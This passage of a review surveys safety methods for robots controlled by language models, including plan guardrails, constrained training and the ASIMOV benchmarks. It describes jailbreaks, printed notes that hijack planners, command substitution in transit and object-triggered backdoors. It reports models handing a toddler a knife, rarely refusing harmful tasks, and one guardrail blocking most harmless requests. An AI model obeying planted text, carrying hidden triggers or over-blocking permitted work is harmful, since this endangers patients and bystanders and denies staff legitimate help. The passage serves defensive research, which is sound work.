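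*PROTEA* (2026) has a language model judge the plan, but limits the model to the objects the plan involves and keeps a memory of earlier steps. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes SafeGate, which checks requests against a library of hazards and asks the user to add a template for any dangerous task the library lacks. SafeGate then monitors the robot while it works. Trials of SafeGate on a real robot gave only qualitative results.

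When a guardrail finds a problem, it can end the task or send the planner an explanation and request a new plan. Replanning is useful when a harmless task has one bad step. For example, if a robot delivering meals plans to wait at a fire exit, it could wait elsewhere and still deliver them. But replanning takes time and gives a compromised planner another chance to get a harmful plan past the guardrail.

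A robot's action can be safe but unauthorised. For example, delivering a sealed box of tablets to the wrong bed breaks no rule about collisions or fire exits. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore proposes two checks, one for safety and one for whether the action belongs to the task the robot was given. In the paper's preliminary tests, the guardrail rejected every unauthorised action that the language models produced. The locked medicine drawer in the hospital robot's requirements applies the same idea in hardware.

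Where the check runs also matters. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on robots whose language model runs in the cloud, in which an intruder on the network replaces a safe command with a dangerous one on its way to the robot. A guardrail in the cloud would miss the attack because it would check only the original command. Developers should run the final check on the robot, or have the robot reject any command without a valid digital signature.

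### How RoboGuard works

RoboGuard lets the developer write a few general rules and works out what they mean in each building:

1. The developer writes rules in ordinary language, such as "keep escape routes clear", and lists the commands the robot can carry out, such as goto(place).
2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of the scene in the form of a graph. The nodes are places it can go and objects it has detected. The links show which places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place.
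3. A separate language model receives the rules, the commands and the map, but not the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request does not reach it. This model reasons through each rule and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a notation for the order of events.
4. Software turns the constraints into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds it the plan one action at a time. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, RoboGuard approves the plan. Otherwise, it replaces the plan with the safety constraints.

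Suppose the hospital robot's map contains a ward, a corridor, a fire exit and a store of oxygen cylinders. The separate language model might write two constraints:

- G(¬goto(store))
- G(goto(exit) → F(¬goto(exit)))

G means "always", F means "now or later" and ¬ means "not". The upper constraint forbids the robot from entering the store. The lower one requires the robot to do something else afterwards whenever it goes to the exit. RoboGuard's instructions to the language model suggest this pattern for rules about obstruction.

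The resulting automaton has three states. It starts in "clear", which is accepting. Going to the exit moves it to "blocking", and any other permitted action moves it back. Going to the store moves it to "violation", which it can never leave.

| Planned destinations | States after each action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, exit | Clear, blocking | Rejected |
| Corridor, exit, ward | Clear, blocking, clear | Approved |
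| Store, ward | Violation, violation | Rejected |

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) contrasts RoboGuard with SELP, which applies temporal logic while the language model is still generating the plan.

### What RoboGuard's theorem guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the final step always produces a plan that satisfies the constraints, even if an attacker completely controls the planner. But the theorem does not show that the constraints are correct or complete, or that the map is accurate. If the robot's camera misses the oxygen cylinders, the language model gets no information that would lead it to write a constraint about the store.

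The constraints can also match the intent of the rules but still leave gaps. In RoboGuard's tests, the "inspect" command also drove the robot to the object. A constraint that forbids only goto(store) would therefore let the robot enter the store to inspect a cylinder. The robot could also go to the exit and then inspect the fire door. This would satisfy the constraint about obstruction, because the second action is not goto(exit), but the robot would still be in the way.

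Linear temporal logic of this kind can express the order of events but not how long they last, so the plan that continues to the ward passes even if the robot waits at the exit for ten minutes. If the robot is already at the exit when RoboGuard rejects a plan, doing nothing satisfies both constraints but leaves the exit blocked. The developer can add commands and constraints to handle such cases, but only the ones they anticipate.

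### RoboGuard's own tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, hitting a person and spying on someone. They worded each in ten ways and tried every version in three simulated environments, which gave 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o, the language model that wrote the constraints, had three rules to apply: respect privacy, do not harm people, and avoid hazardous areas.

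| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request framed as fiction | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, informed after each attempt whether RoboGuard had blocked it | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the map and the constraints | – | 5.2% |

The attacks in the bottom two rows are adaptive. These attacks succeeded only slightly more often even when the attacker had every constraint, as the theorem suggests. The remaining failures came from missing constraints. In some trials, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. However, RoboPAIR had only five rounds to improve each attack, and the attacker could not alter the map.

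Attacks in the simulated office building succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the separate language model reasoned step by step, and 12.8 per cent of the time when it did not. Making the model's output more random raised the rate without reasoning to 25.7 per cent, but did not affect the rate with reasoning.

The researchers then put RoboGuard on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a lidar. All 35 RoboPAIR attacks worked without the guardrail and none worked with it, while the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. In one trial, the robot had orders to find a person and run into them. Its map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed it to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the rest of the plan.

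These are good results for a physical test, but the samples are small. Even if the 35 trials were independent, the true success rate of the attacks could still be about 8 per cent, and the trials were not fully independent because they covered only seven behaviours. With no errors in ten safe tasks, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The safe tasks, such as inspecting a plant or finding somewhere to sit, were also far from borderline.

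### Six guardrails on the same household tasks

Wang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison tests the guardrails under equal conditions, using 300 unsafe and 300 safe tasks from SafeAgentBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated home. The dangers include fire, electric shock and poisoning. The researchers disguised the unsafe requests with five kinds of attack and counted a case as harmful only if the simulated robot caused the harm. They checked this from the final state of the home where possible, and otherwise had a language model judge the robot's actions.

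They ran everything with two planners, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Guardrail and what it checks | Harm with GPT-4o | Harm with DeepSeek | Safe requests blocked, DeepSeek | Guardrail's own time per safe task, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, request text | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, request text | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
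| MADRA, request text | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
| RoboGuard, plan | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec, each action | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe, each action | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

Every guardrail reduced harm, and RoboSafe reduced it most. But with GPT-4o, RoboSafe also blocked 91.0 per cent of safe requests, and the robot completed only 11 per cent of safe tasks, compared with 65 per cent without a guardrail. It intervened in 92.8 per cent of unsafe cases, so it barely distinguished between safe and unsafe requests. Blocking 91 per cent of requests at random would have reduced harm to about 4.3 per cent, lower than RoboSafe's figure.

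RoboSafe may do better with planners other than Wang and colleagues', which outputs its list of actions directly. *RoboSafe* (2025) reports tests on the same benchmark with three planning methods, including one that reasons between actions and one that writes its plans as computer code. RoboSafe's rules also used the simulator's record of every object, which a real robot would have to replace with error-prone perception.

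Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at telling harmful requests from safe ones when it checked only the text of the request. With GPT-4o as the planner, it stopped 60 per cent of the attacks and blocked 2.7 per cent of the safe requests. It missed 67 per cent of the requests reworded to sound harmless, compared with 15 per cent of those from RoboPAIR. Without any guardrail, though, the reworded requests led to harm in 32 per cent of cases, the lowest figure for any of the five attacks, perhaps because the rewording removed some of the harmful detail along with the suspicious words. For the same reason, the high rate of agreement that Yeke and colleagues measured on still images probably overstates the physical danger.

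When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the plan instead of the request, it missed slightly more attacks and its false-positive rate rose from 2.7 to 21.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. "Slice", for example, is a normal step in making a salad.

#### Why adding images made detection worse

Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard can also take the robot's camera image as input. This ought to help with hazards that the text does not mention, but both classifiers missed more attacks with the image than without it:

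| Classifier and what it checks | Attacks missed, text only | Attacks missed, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, request | 40.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan | 44.4% | 66.1% |
| EMBGuard, request | 33.1% | 64.1% |
| EMBGuard, plan | 38.0% | 66.2% |

The figures are for GPT-4o, and the pattern was the same with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues suggest that the image pushes the classifier towards a verdict of "safe" because most of it shows harmless household objects. In line with this, the image also reduced false positives, from 21.7 to 11.7 per cent when Llama Guard 3 Vision checked plans.

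The classifiers may therefore have become more lenient overall rather than worse at telling safe from unsafe. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show which is true. Until then, developers should not assume that a guardrail with a camera is better than one without.

#### What the delays mean for a robot

RoboGuard's checks took 7.6 seconds per safe task. A delivery robot at full speed would travel about 11 metres in that time. RoboGuard can make a robot wait before it starts a task, but it cannot replace the distance-based filter that stops the robot when someone steps out of a doorway.

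Early checks also save time on the tasks they stop. When Llama Guard 3 Vision blocked a task based on the text of the request, the episode took 2 to 6 per cent as long as it did with the unguarded robot. When it blocked a plan, the episode took 30 to 88 per cent as long, because the planner had already run. Some RoboGuard blocks took almost four times as long as the unguarded task, because each rejected plan led to another round of planning.

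### Why the results for RoboGuard differ

In its developers' tests, RoboGuard prevented 97 to 98 per cent of the harm from RoboPAIR. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it prevented only about 40 per cent of the harm from the same attack, and half of the harm overall. Yeke and colleagues similarly found that RoboGuard reduced the average rate of agreement to RoboPAIR's requests from 57 to 36 per cent, but did not change the rate for requests reworded to sound ordinary.

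Several differences between the tests could explain the gap:

- The developers' tasks mostly concern where a mobile robot goes, and a constraint such as G(¬goto(store)) suits these well. Household accidents depend more on what the robot does with objects, such as heating the wrong thing.
- RoboGuard enforces only the rules it receives. Three rules about privacy, injury and hazardous areas fit the seven behaviours in the original tests closely, but give little guidance about which objects are dangerous together.
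- The original tests gave RoboGuard the kind of map it was designed for. Yeke and colleagues had to construct maps for image collections that did not include them.
- The developers counted successful jailbreaks, Yeke and colleagues counted agreement, and Wang and colleagues counted harm in the simulated home. The starting points also differed, at 92 per cent for RoboPAIR in the developers' tests and 50 per cent in the simulated home.

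Yeke and colleagues found that missing detail was another cause. RoboGuard checks a plan written in the robot's commands, and the translation into those commands sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently". If the robot's only command is pour(water, cup), the plan is the same for cold and boiling water, so no constraint on the plan can block one and allow the other. A developer can fix this by adding temperature and force to the commands.

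The 82 per cent "bypass rate" that Wang and colleagues report for RoboGuard probably includes cases in which it rejected a plan and then approved a revised one. They define the rate as the share of unsafe cases in which the guardrail never intervened, which would mean that RoboGuard intervened in only 18 per cent of cases. Even if every one of those interventions had prevented harm, the harm rate would have fallen only from 47.7 to about 30 per cent, but it fell to 23.9. Wang and colleagues also credit replanning with much of the benefit, which is consistent with this explanation.

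The independent results are a better guide to how well RoboGuard would work on a household robot without changes. The original results are more relevant to a wheeled robot with a good map and rules written for its building, but nobody outside the team has repeated them yet.

### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in the comparison were harmful, whereas hardly any would be in a hospital. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests to the delivery robot are harmful, and the guardrails perform as they did with GPT-4o:

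| Guardrail | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,990 | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, request text | About 6 | About 268 | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, request text and image | About 5 | About 167 | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, plan text | About 6 | About 2,165 | 0.3% |
| AgentSpec, each action | About 2 | About 336 | 0.6% |
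| RoboSafe, each action | About 9 | About 9,090 | 0.1% |

If the robot receives 200 requests a day, Llama Guard 3 Vision would wrongly block about five of them, which staff might tolerate. RoboSafe would block about 182, and staff would switch it off. Guardrails also prevent fewer harms than the number of harmful requests they block, because some of those requests would have failed anyway. About five of the ten harmful requests would lead to harm without a guardrail, compared with about two if Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the request text.

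The developer can reduce false alarms by checking only the requests that could do serious damage. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests involve medicines, hot liquids or restricted areas, and these include nine of the ten harmful ones. At the same error rates, Llama Guard 3 Vision would stop about five harmful requests and wrongly block about 13 others, so more than a quarter of its blocks would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because a classifier is most likely to mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones when they involve medicines or hot liquids.

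Another option is for the robot to ask a person to confirm a suspicious request instead of blocking it. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the robot has to ask someone other than the person who made the request, because an attacker would confirm their own request.

### Misleading text on signs and objects

An attacker could try to control a robot with a note on a wall, because a vision-language model also processes any writing in the camera image and may treat it as an instruction. If the map used by the RoboGuard guardrail includes text from labels, an attacker's note could also reach the guardrail's own language model, which is supposed to be shielded.

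In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes on a table where a robot arm was meant to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models to plan the next action, but no robot carried out the plans. The 20 notes included false labels, changed sorting rules and orders that appeared to come from an operator or a safety system.

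Notes that claimed authority worked 57 to 80 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while false labels never worked. More detailed instructions from the user did not protect the robot. Notes meant to change the sorting rule always failed when the user only named a basket, but when the user spelled out the rule, they worked 38 per cent of the time on Gemini and 20 per cent on GPT-4o.

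The success rate is the product of two factors:

chance of success = chance that the model mentions the note × chance that it then obeys

For GPT-4o, this is 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27. The researchers tested three defences:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Model obeyed a note it mentioned | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success, no defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
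| Attack success, instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attack success, separate check of the plan against the user's command | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Attack success, all text in the image covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Covering the text works because it removes the note before the model receives the image. Telling the model to ignore text only makes it less likely to follow the note. With GPT-4o, two of the notes still worked every time when the user had spelled out the sorting rule.

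The zeros in the bottom row cover 5,400 trials, but these were ten near-identical repeats of each of 540 combinations of model, note, command and table layout. All the notes were clearly printed and in the same position. Text detection software might miss handwriting or a note at a steep angle, and Samarakoon and colleagues left tests of notes optimised against the defences for future work.

The robot could still sort fruit with all text covered, but a hospital robot has to read room numbers and medicine labels. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) describes a defence that blurs only the text it rates as risky. The defence often reduced successful attacks by more than 80 per cent, but the tests concerned wearable devices such as smart glasses, not robots.

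#### Distinguishing useful warnings from false instructions

Some signs ought to override the user. If a nurse sends the robot down a corridor and a sign there says the floor is closed, the robot should not go on. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether software can follow such signs while ignoring misleading ones. Their defence has three steps, each of which uses a vision-language model:

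1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the image, without acting on them.
2. A judge compares the list with the user's instruction and rules for that type of work, and labels the text as helpful or misleading.
3. A planner follows the text if the label is "helpful" and the user if it is "misleading".

Chang and colleagues tested this on image-editing software and on planning tasks for a household robot. Misleading text succeeded in 2.5 per cent of cases on average, and most models followed helpful text more than 95 per cent of the time. A filter that removed all embedded instructions from the image-editing tasks stopped all the misleading text, but also all the helpful text.

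The researchers also demonstrated the defence on a small robot arm. A user asked the arm to put a toy in a box, with a handwritten warning nearby that the paint was wet. GPT-4o ignored the warning without the defence, but the defended system alerted the user. In edited street scenes, the defended model stopped at a "Road Closed" sign and ignored an advertisement that said to turn right. These are single examples, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The three model calls also add a delay, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem in driving.

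If the judge in this design wrongly labels a forged sign as helpful, the planner follows the sign and disregards the user. It would be safer to let text in the surroundings restrict what the robot does but never give it a new task. A sign could then keep the robot out of a corridor, but could not send it to another ward or change who receives the medicine.

The safer arrangement limits the damage from an attack but doesn't prevent it. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, a note forbidding the correct basket was among the most effective, succeeding 67 per cent of the time on average across the three models. With the safer arrangement, the robot would respond to such a note by stopping and calling a member of staff instead of choosing another basket. Someone could still delay the meals by writing a false sign, so the developer might also have the robot check signs against the hospital's list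 of closed corridors.

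## Training the robot's own model to behave safely

Guardrails and safety filters correct a model's unsafe choices. Developers can also train the model to make fewer of them, either by letting it practise with a limit on how much harm it may cause or by teaching it written rules. Training adds no delay while the robot works, but it depends on data that nobody has tampered with.

### Reinforcement learning with a limit on harm

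In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task, usually in simulation, and a program adjusts it towards the actions that earned the most reward. Suppose the hospital delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each bump. It still gains a point from a delivery with nine bumps. A much larger penalty might teach it never to leave its charging bay, so the developer has to guess a penalty in between.

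Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm apart. The developer sets a limit b on the harm, and the training problem becomes

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

Here π is the model's way of choosing actions, rₜ is the reward at step t, and cₜ is the safety cost, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight.

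The Lagrangian form combines the two parts, using a penalty λ that changes during training:

min_π max_(λ ≥ 0) [ −J(π) + λ (C(π) − b) ]

The program improves the model under the current penalty, measures the average cost C, and then changes λ by η(C − b), where b is the cost limit and η is a small step size. If the limit is 2, the measured cost is 5 and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.3. Once the cost falls below 2, λ shrinks and training gives more weight to the task again.

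Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a simulated household robot. They drew on 150,000 computer-generated homes and counted five kinds of violation:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- damaging fragile things near the target
- making a badly placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
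- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

They set the limit at a fifth of the cost of FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success. The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run.

| Simulated task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
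| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, SafeVLA had 84 per cent fewer safety violations than FLaRe, and its success rate was no lower. However, its limit on violations is set relative to a robot not trained for safety, and it still averaged eight violations per run on the fetching task.

The hazards in the training homes mattered as much as the method. When the researchers trained the model in one-room homes without these hazards, its cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5 per cent.

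The evidence from real hardware is limited. The team ran a trained model on a two-armed robot, which picked up objects while avoiding obstacles, but they published videos rather than success rates. Other software first converted the camera images into object positions, so the demonstration did not test whether the model could recognise hazards from real camera images.

### Why a limit on average cost permits rare, severe harm

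If the limit is an average of two violations per run, a robot can meet it by gently bumping into something twice in every run, or by touching nothing in 98 runs out of 100 and hitting things 100 times in each of the other two.

SafeVLA also gives a nudged door and a falling knife the same cost of 1 per step. A developer could give the worst harm a cost of 1,000, but a limit of 2 on the average cost per run would still permit that harm once in 500 runs. A delivery robot handling 200 requests a day would complete 500 runs in two and a half days.

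Making the limit stricter does not solve the problem, because only harm that occurs during training is measured. If a harm happens once in a million runs and the model practises for 100,000 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that it never happens in training, in which case the measured harm is zero.

Zhang and colleagues examined the worst runs as well as the average. In their main comparison, no SafeVLA run had a safety cost above 10, and its highest was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's highest. But when they changed the colours in the fetching task, SafeVLA's average safety cost was 15.3, so some of those runs must have exceeded 10.

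#### Training on the worst moment instead

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the running total of harm with the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, a quantity used in reachability analysis. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate this margin. Training optimises only the task reward where the estimate is well above zero, and only the return to safety elsewhere.

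Training the critic requires a safety margin for every image, and writing these by hand would take too long. Instead, a vision-language model rates each image on factors such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The researchers calibrate these ratings against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

The evaluation compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, a learned barrier function that acts as a separate filter. A run counted as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. The table gives this success rate and the average safety cost across 200 runs.

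| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22%, 2.7 | 18%, 1.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Household robot, find an object | 59%, 1.8 | 24%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household robot, find and fetch | 34%, 9.0 | 18%, 6.3 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Franka arm reaching past an obstacle | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.5 |

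ShieldVLA succeeded most often on every task. In these figures, its cost is on average 48 per cent lower than SafeVLA's, although the paper's abstract gives 57 per cent. All the tests were in simulation, and Tayal and Nambi say physical robots are the next step.

The stricter count also lowers SafeVLA's success rates. Its own paper reports 86.5 per cent for finding and 63.7 per cent for fetching, but counts runs with violations as successes. If the two teams' runs are comparable, about a third of the successful searches and nearly half of the successful fetches involved at least one violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures this gap between success and safety.

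ShieldVLA does not eliminate rare harm either. Its critic scores an action by the worst moment that follows, but averages that score over the possible outcomes. If an action leads to a margin of +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −10 in the other, the average is 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89, and the critic rates the action as safe. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the method needs plenty of practice close to danger, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

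One way to give the robot more of that practice without breaking anything is to predict the harm its actions would cause. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes constrained training in which a video world model makes these predictions.

### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmarks

A robot that avoids collisions may still put bleach in a cup. Developers can write rules against such actions in words, as Google DeepMind did in its 2024 "Robot Constitution", which The Verge Today's *Google deepmind gemini robotics ai models* describes as inspired by Isaac Asimov. A language model chose tasks for a group of robots, and the rules instructed it not to injure people and to avoid tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a supervisor with an off switch watched them.

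A developer can put the rules in the model's prompt or use them in training, for instance by having the model criticise its own answers against the rules and then training it on the corrected answers. Rules in a prompt are easy to change but also easier to override. In Yeke and colleagues' tests, the safety prompt did little against harmful instructions reworded to sound ordinary. Rules learned in training remain when the prompt changes, but correcting a bad one requires more training.

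#### How the questions were made

Google DeepMind tests its models' knowledge of physical danger with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. For the first version, released in 2025, researchers used text and image generators to turn real scenes and hospital injury reports into questions about undesirable situations. They scored each model by how often its answers agreed with people's judgements. The best score was 84.3 per cent, achieved using rules that software had written from the data, while rules written by people led to lower scores.

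*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced the second version. It tests common-sense knowledge, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift or whether a robot should hand hot coffee to a child. The researchers again started from injury reports, and also from robots' operating limits, and generated videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous.

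Two newer versions test what a model does with this knowledge. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the reasoning model that plans for the Gemini Robotics system. The benchmark measures whether this model refuses unsafe calls from the VLA that moves the robot, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

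ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November 2026, the same day that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's latest VLA. Google reported 99.5 per cent jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). If that means one attack in 200 succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

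#### Google's other safety results

Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports "significant gains" on benchmarks for following safety instructions and responding to people nearby. A robot that has stopped for a person resumes only when the space is empty, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

The company ran these tests itself, and an improvement over the previous model is weak evidence of how much risk remains. In April 2026, Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* described the model of that name as the company's safest for robotics to date, but the same model accepted most of Yeke and colleagues' reworded instructions.

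### Why a right answer about danger does not show safe movement

A question about danger usually includes the relevant facts. If it mentions a toddler and a knife, the model only has to know that toddlers should not have knives. A robot also has to notice the toddler, recognise that it is holding a knife, and connect the two before it lets go.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always responded safely in text, but in simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the 30 per cent rate does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.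 But the comparison shows that text-only tests can greatly overstate a robot's safety.

Models may also fail to refuse tasks that are obviously dangerous. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test in which researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 five hazardous tasks to perform with pairs of real robot arms. They recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of these came from one model on one task. If each model attempted each task equally often, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The refusal count does not measure how many tasks the arms completed. A clumsy robot may fail to do harm without refusing, but this is a poor safeguard because developers are working to make robots less clumsy.

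A model that recognises a danger may still not control its movements precisely enough to avoid it. A VLA can describe a cup of soup as hot and then spill it on a patient because it gripped the cup too low. None of the ASIMOV questions about hot drinks would detect this failure.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then does what the attacker chose. For example, the delivery robot might work correctly for months but drive to the loading bay whenever a yellow umbrella is in view.

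Imitation learning makes this possible because it copies whatever the demonstrations contain. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues give the usual formula, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(aₜ | o₍≤ₜ₎, ℓ) ]

Here o₍≤ₜ₎ is everything the robot has sensed so far, ℓ the instruction and aₜ the demonstrated action. The formula rewards the model equally for reproducing poisoned and genuine demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, contains about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions, more than a developer can watch.

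According to Liu and colleagues, the problem can then grow if the robot learns from its own experience, because it may store the triggered behaviour as a legitimate example and train on it again. If the attacker poisons a world model that generates practice data, that model can also pass the backdoor to robots that never used the original poisoned examples.

*BEAT*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, describes backdoors in robot agents based on vision-language models, where the trigger can be an ordinary object. Because an object looks different from every angle, the researchers trained the model on many views, and then on matched inputs with and without the trigger. The attack succeeded up to 80 per cent of the time, including with the object in unfamiliar places. The agents still did well on normal tasks, so a developer who checked only task performance would find nothing wrong.

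#### Removing a backdoor

Developers can search the data for the backdoor, search the finished model for the trigger, or retrain the model in the hope of erasing both.

Data checks include recording who supplied each demonstration, rejecting files without a valid signature, and searching for examples whose actions differ from those usually paired with similar images. Spot checks are less effective. If 1,000 of a million demonstrations are poisoned and a reviewer watches 1,000 at random, the reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned demonstration. The reviewer must also recognise it, which is hard if it only shows a robot driving past an umbrella to a loading bay.

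Trigger searches come from research on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each possible answer y in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for every image:

min_(m, δ) E[ L( f(x ⊕ δ), y ) ] + β |m|

As in the notation for adversarial patches, |m| is the area of the patch and β is how strongly the search favours small patches. If a 20-pixel patch makes the model read every traffic sign as "80", while the other answers need patches of hundreds of pixels, the model probably has a backdoor for "80".

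This works because a sign classifier has a short list of answers. A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, and the attacker's goal may be a sequence of actions that are each harmless on their own. A search for a flat patch may also miss a trigger that is a solid object.

The simplest remedy for a backdoor is to retrain the model on trusted demonstrations. But those demonstrations don't contain the trigger, so retraining may do little to change how the model responds to it. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors in VLAs, a particular risk when a developer outsources training. Its backdoor survived common image disturbances and further fine-tuning.

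Testing of these remedies on robot models lags far behind research on the attacks. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI has a section on backdoor defences for visual models. The survey of VLA safety groups training-time defences under headings such as constrained training, unlearning and human correction, but has no heading for finding or removing backdoors. For now, a developer has better reason to trust demonstrations with a known origin than a scan of the finished model. The speed limit in the delivery robot's separate safety controller would still apply even if somebody opened the yellow umbrella.

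### Built-in safety or separate modules

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that training alone can never be enough. Robots in homes and hospitals will meet hazards absent from their training data, and the most serious failures are the rarest in that data. If the model makes a mistake in such a situation, and safety exists only inside the model, nothing else can stop the robot from acting on the mistake.

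They therefore want every command to pass through a separate guardrail that shares no parameters or training goals with the model. One gate would check plans for meaning and context, another would keep movements within physical limits, and the two would exchange information. As an illustration rather than an experimental result, suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan checker with a fixed rule about hot objects and children might stop the robot mid-movement, still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the movement gate would instead increase the distance the robot keeps from the child, say from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot would put the pan down farther away.

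The best argument for built-in safety is that the robot's own model has more information than a small separate filter. The model has the camera image, the instruction and the task so far, while the filter has only distances and speeds. A separate module with the same information would be about as large as the robot's model and as hard to verify. Kim and colleagues concede that such modules may also share training data with the model they check, and so make the same mistakes.

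Built-in safety also avoids conflict between the planner and the filter. The AEGIS filter sometimes pushed a robot arm into positions that the VLA had never learned to handle. A model that has practised avoiding obstacles can plan a route around them from the start. Tayal and Nambi's results support this. ShieldVLA succeeded more often than the separate VisionCBF filter on all five tasks, and its cost was not clearly higher on any of them. The largest difference in VisionCBF's favour was 1.4 for ShieldVLA against 1.2 for VisionCBF. But VisionCBF learned its barrier from images, and a filter with accurate distance measurements might have done better.

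#### New objects, rooms and instructions

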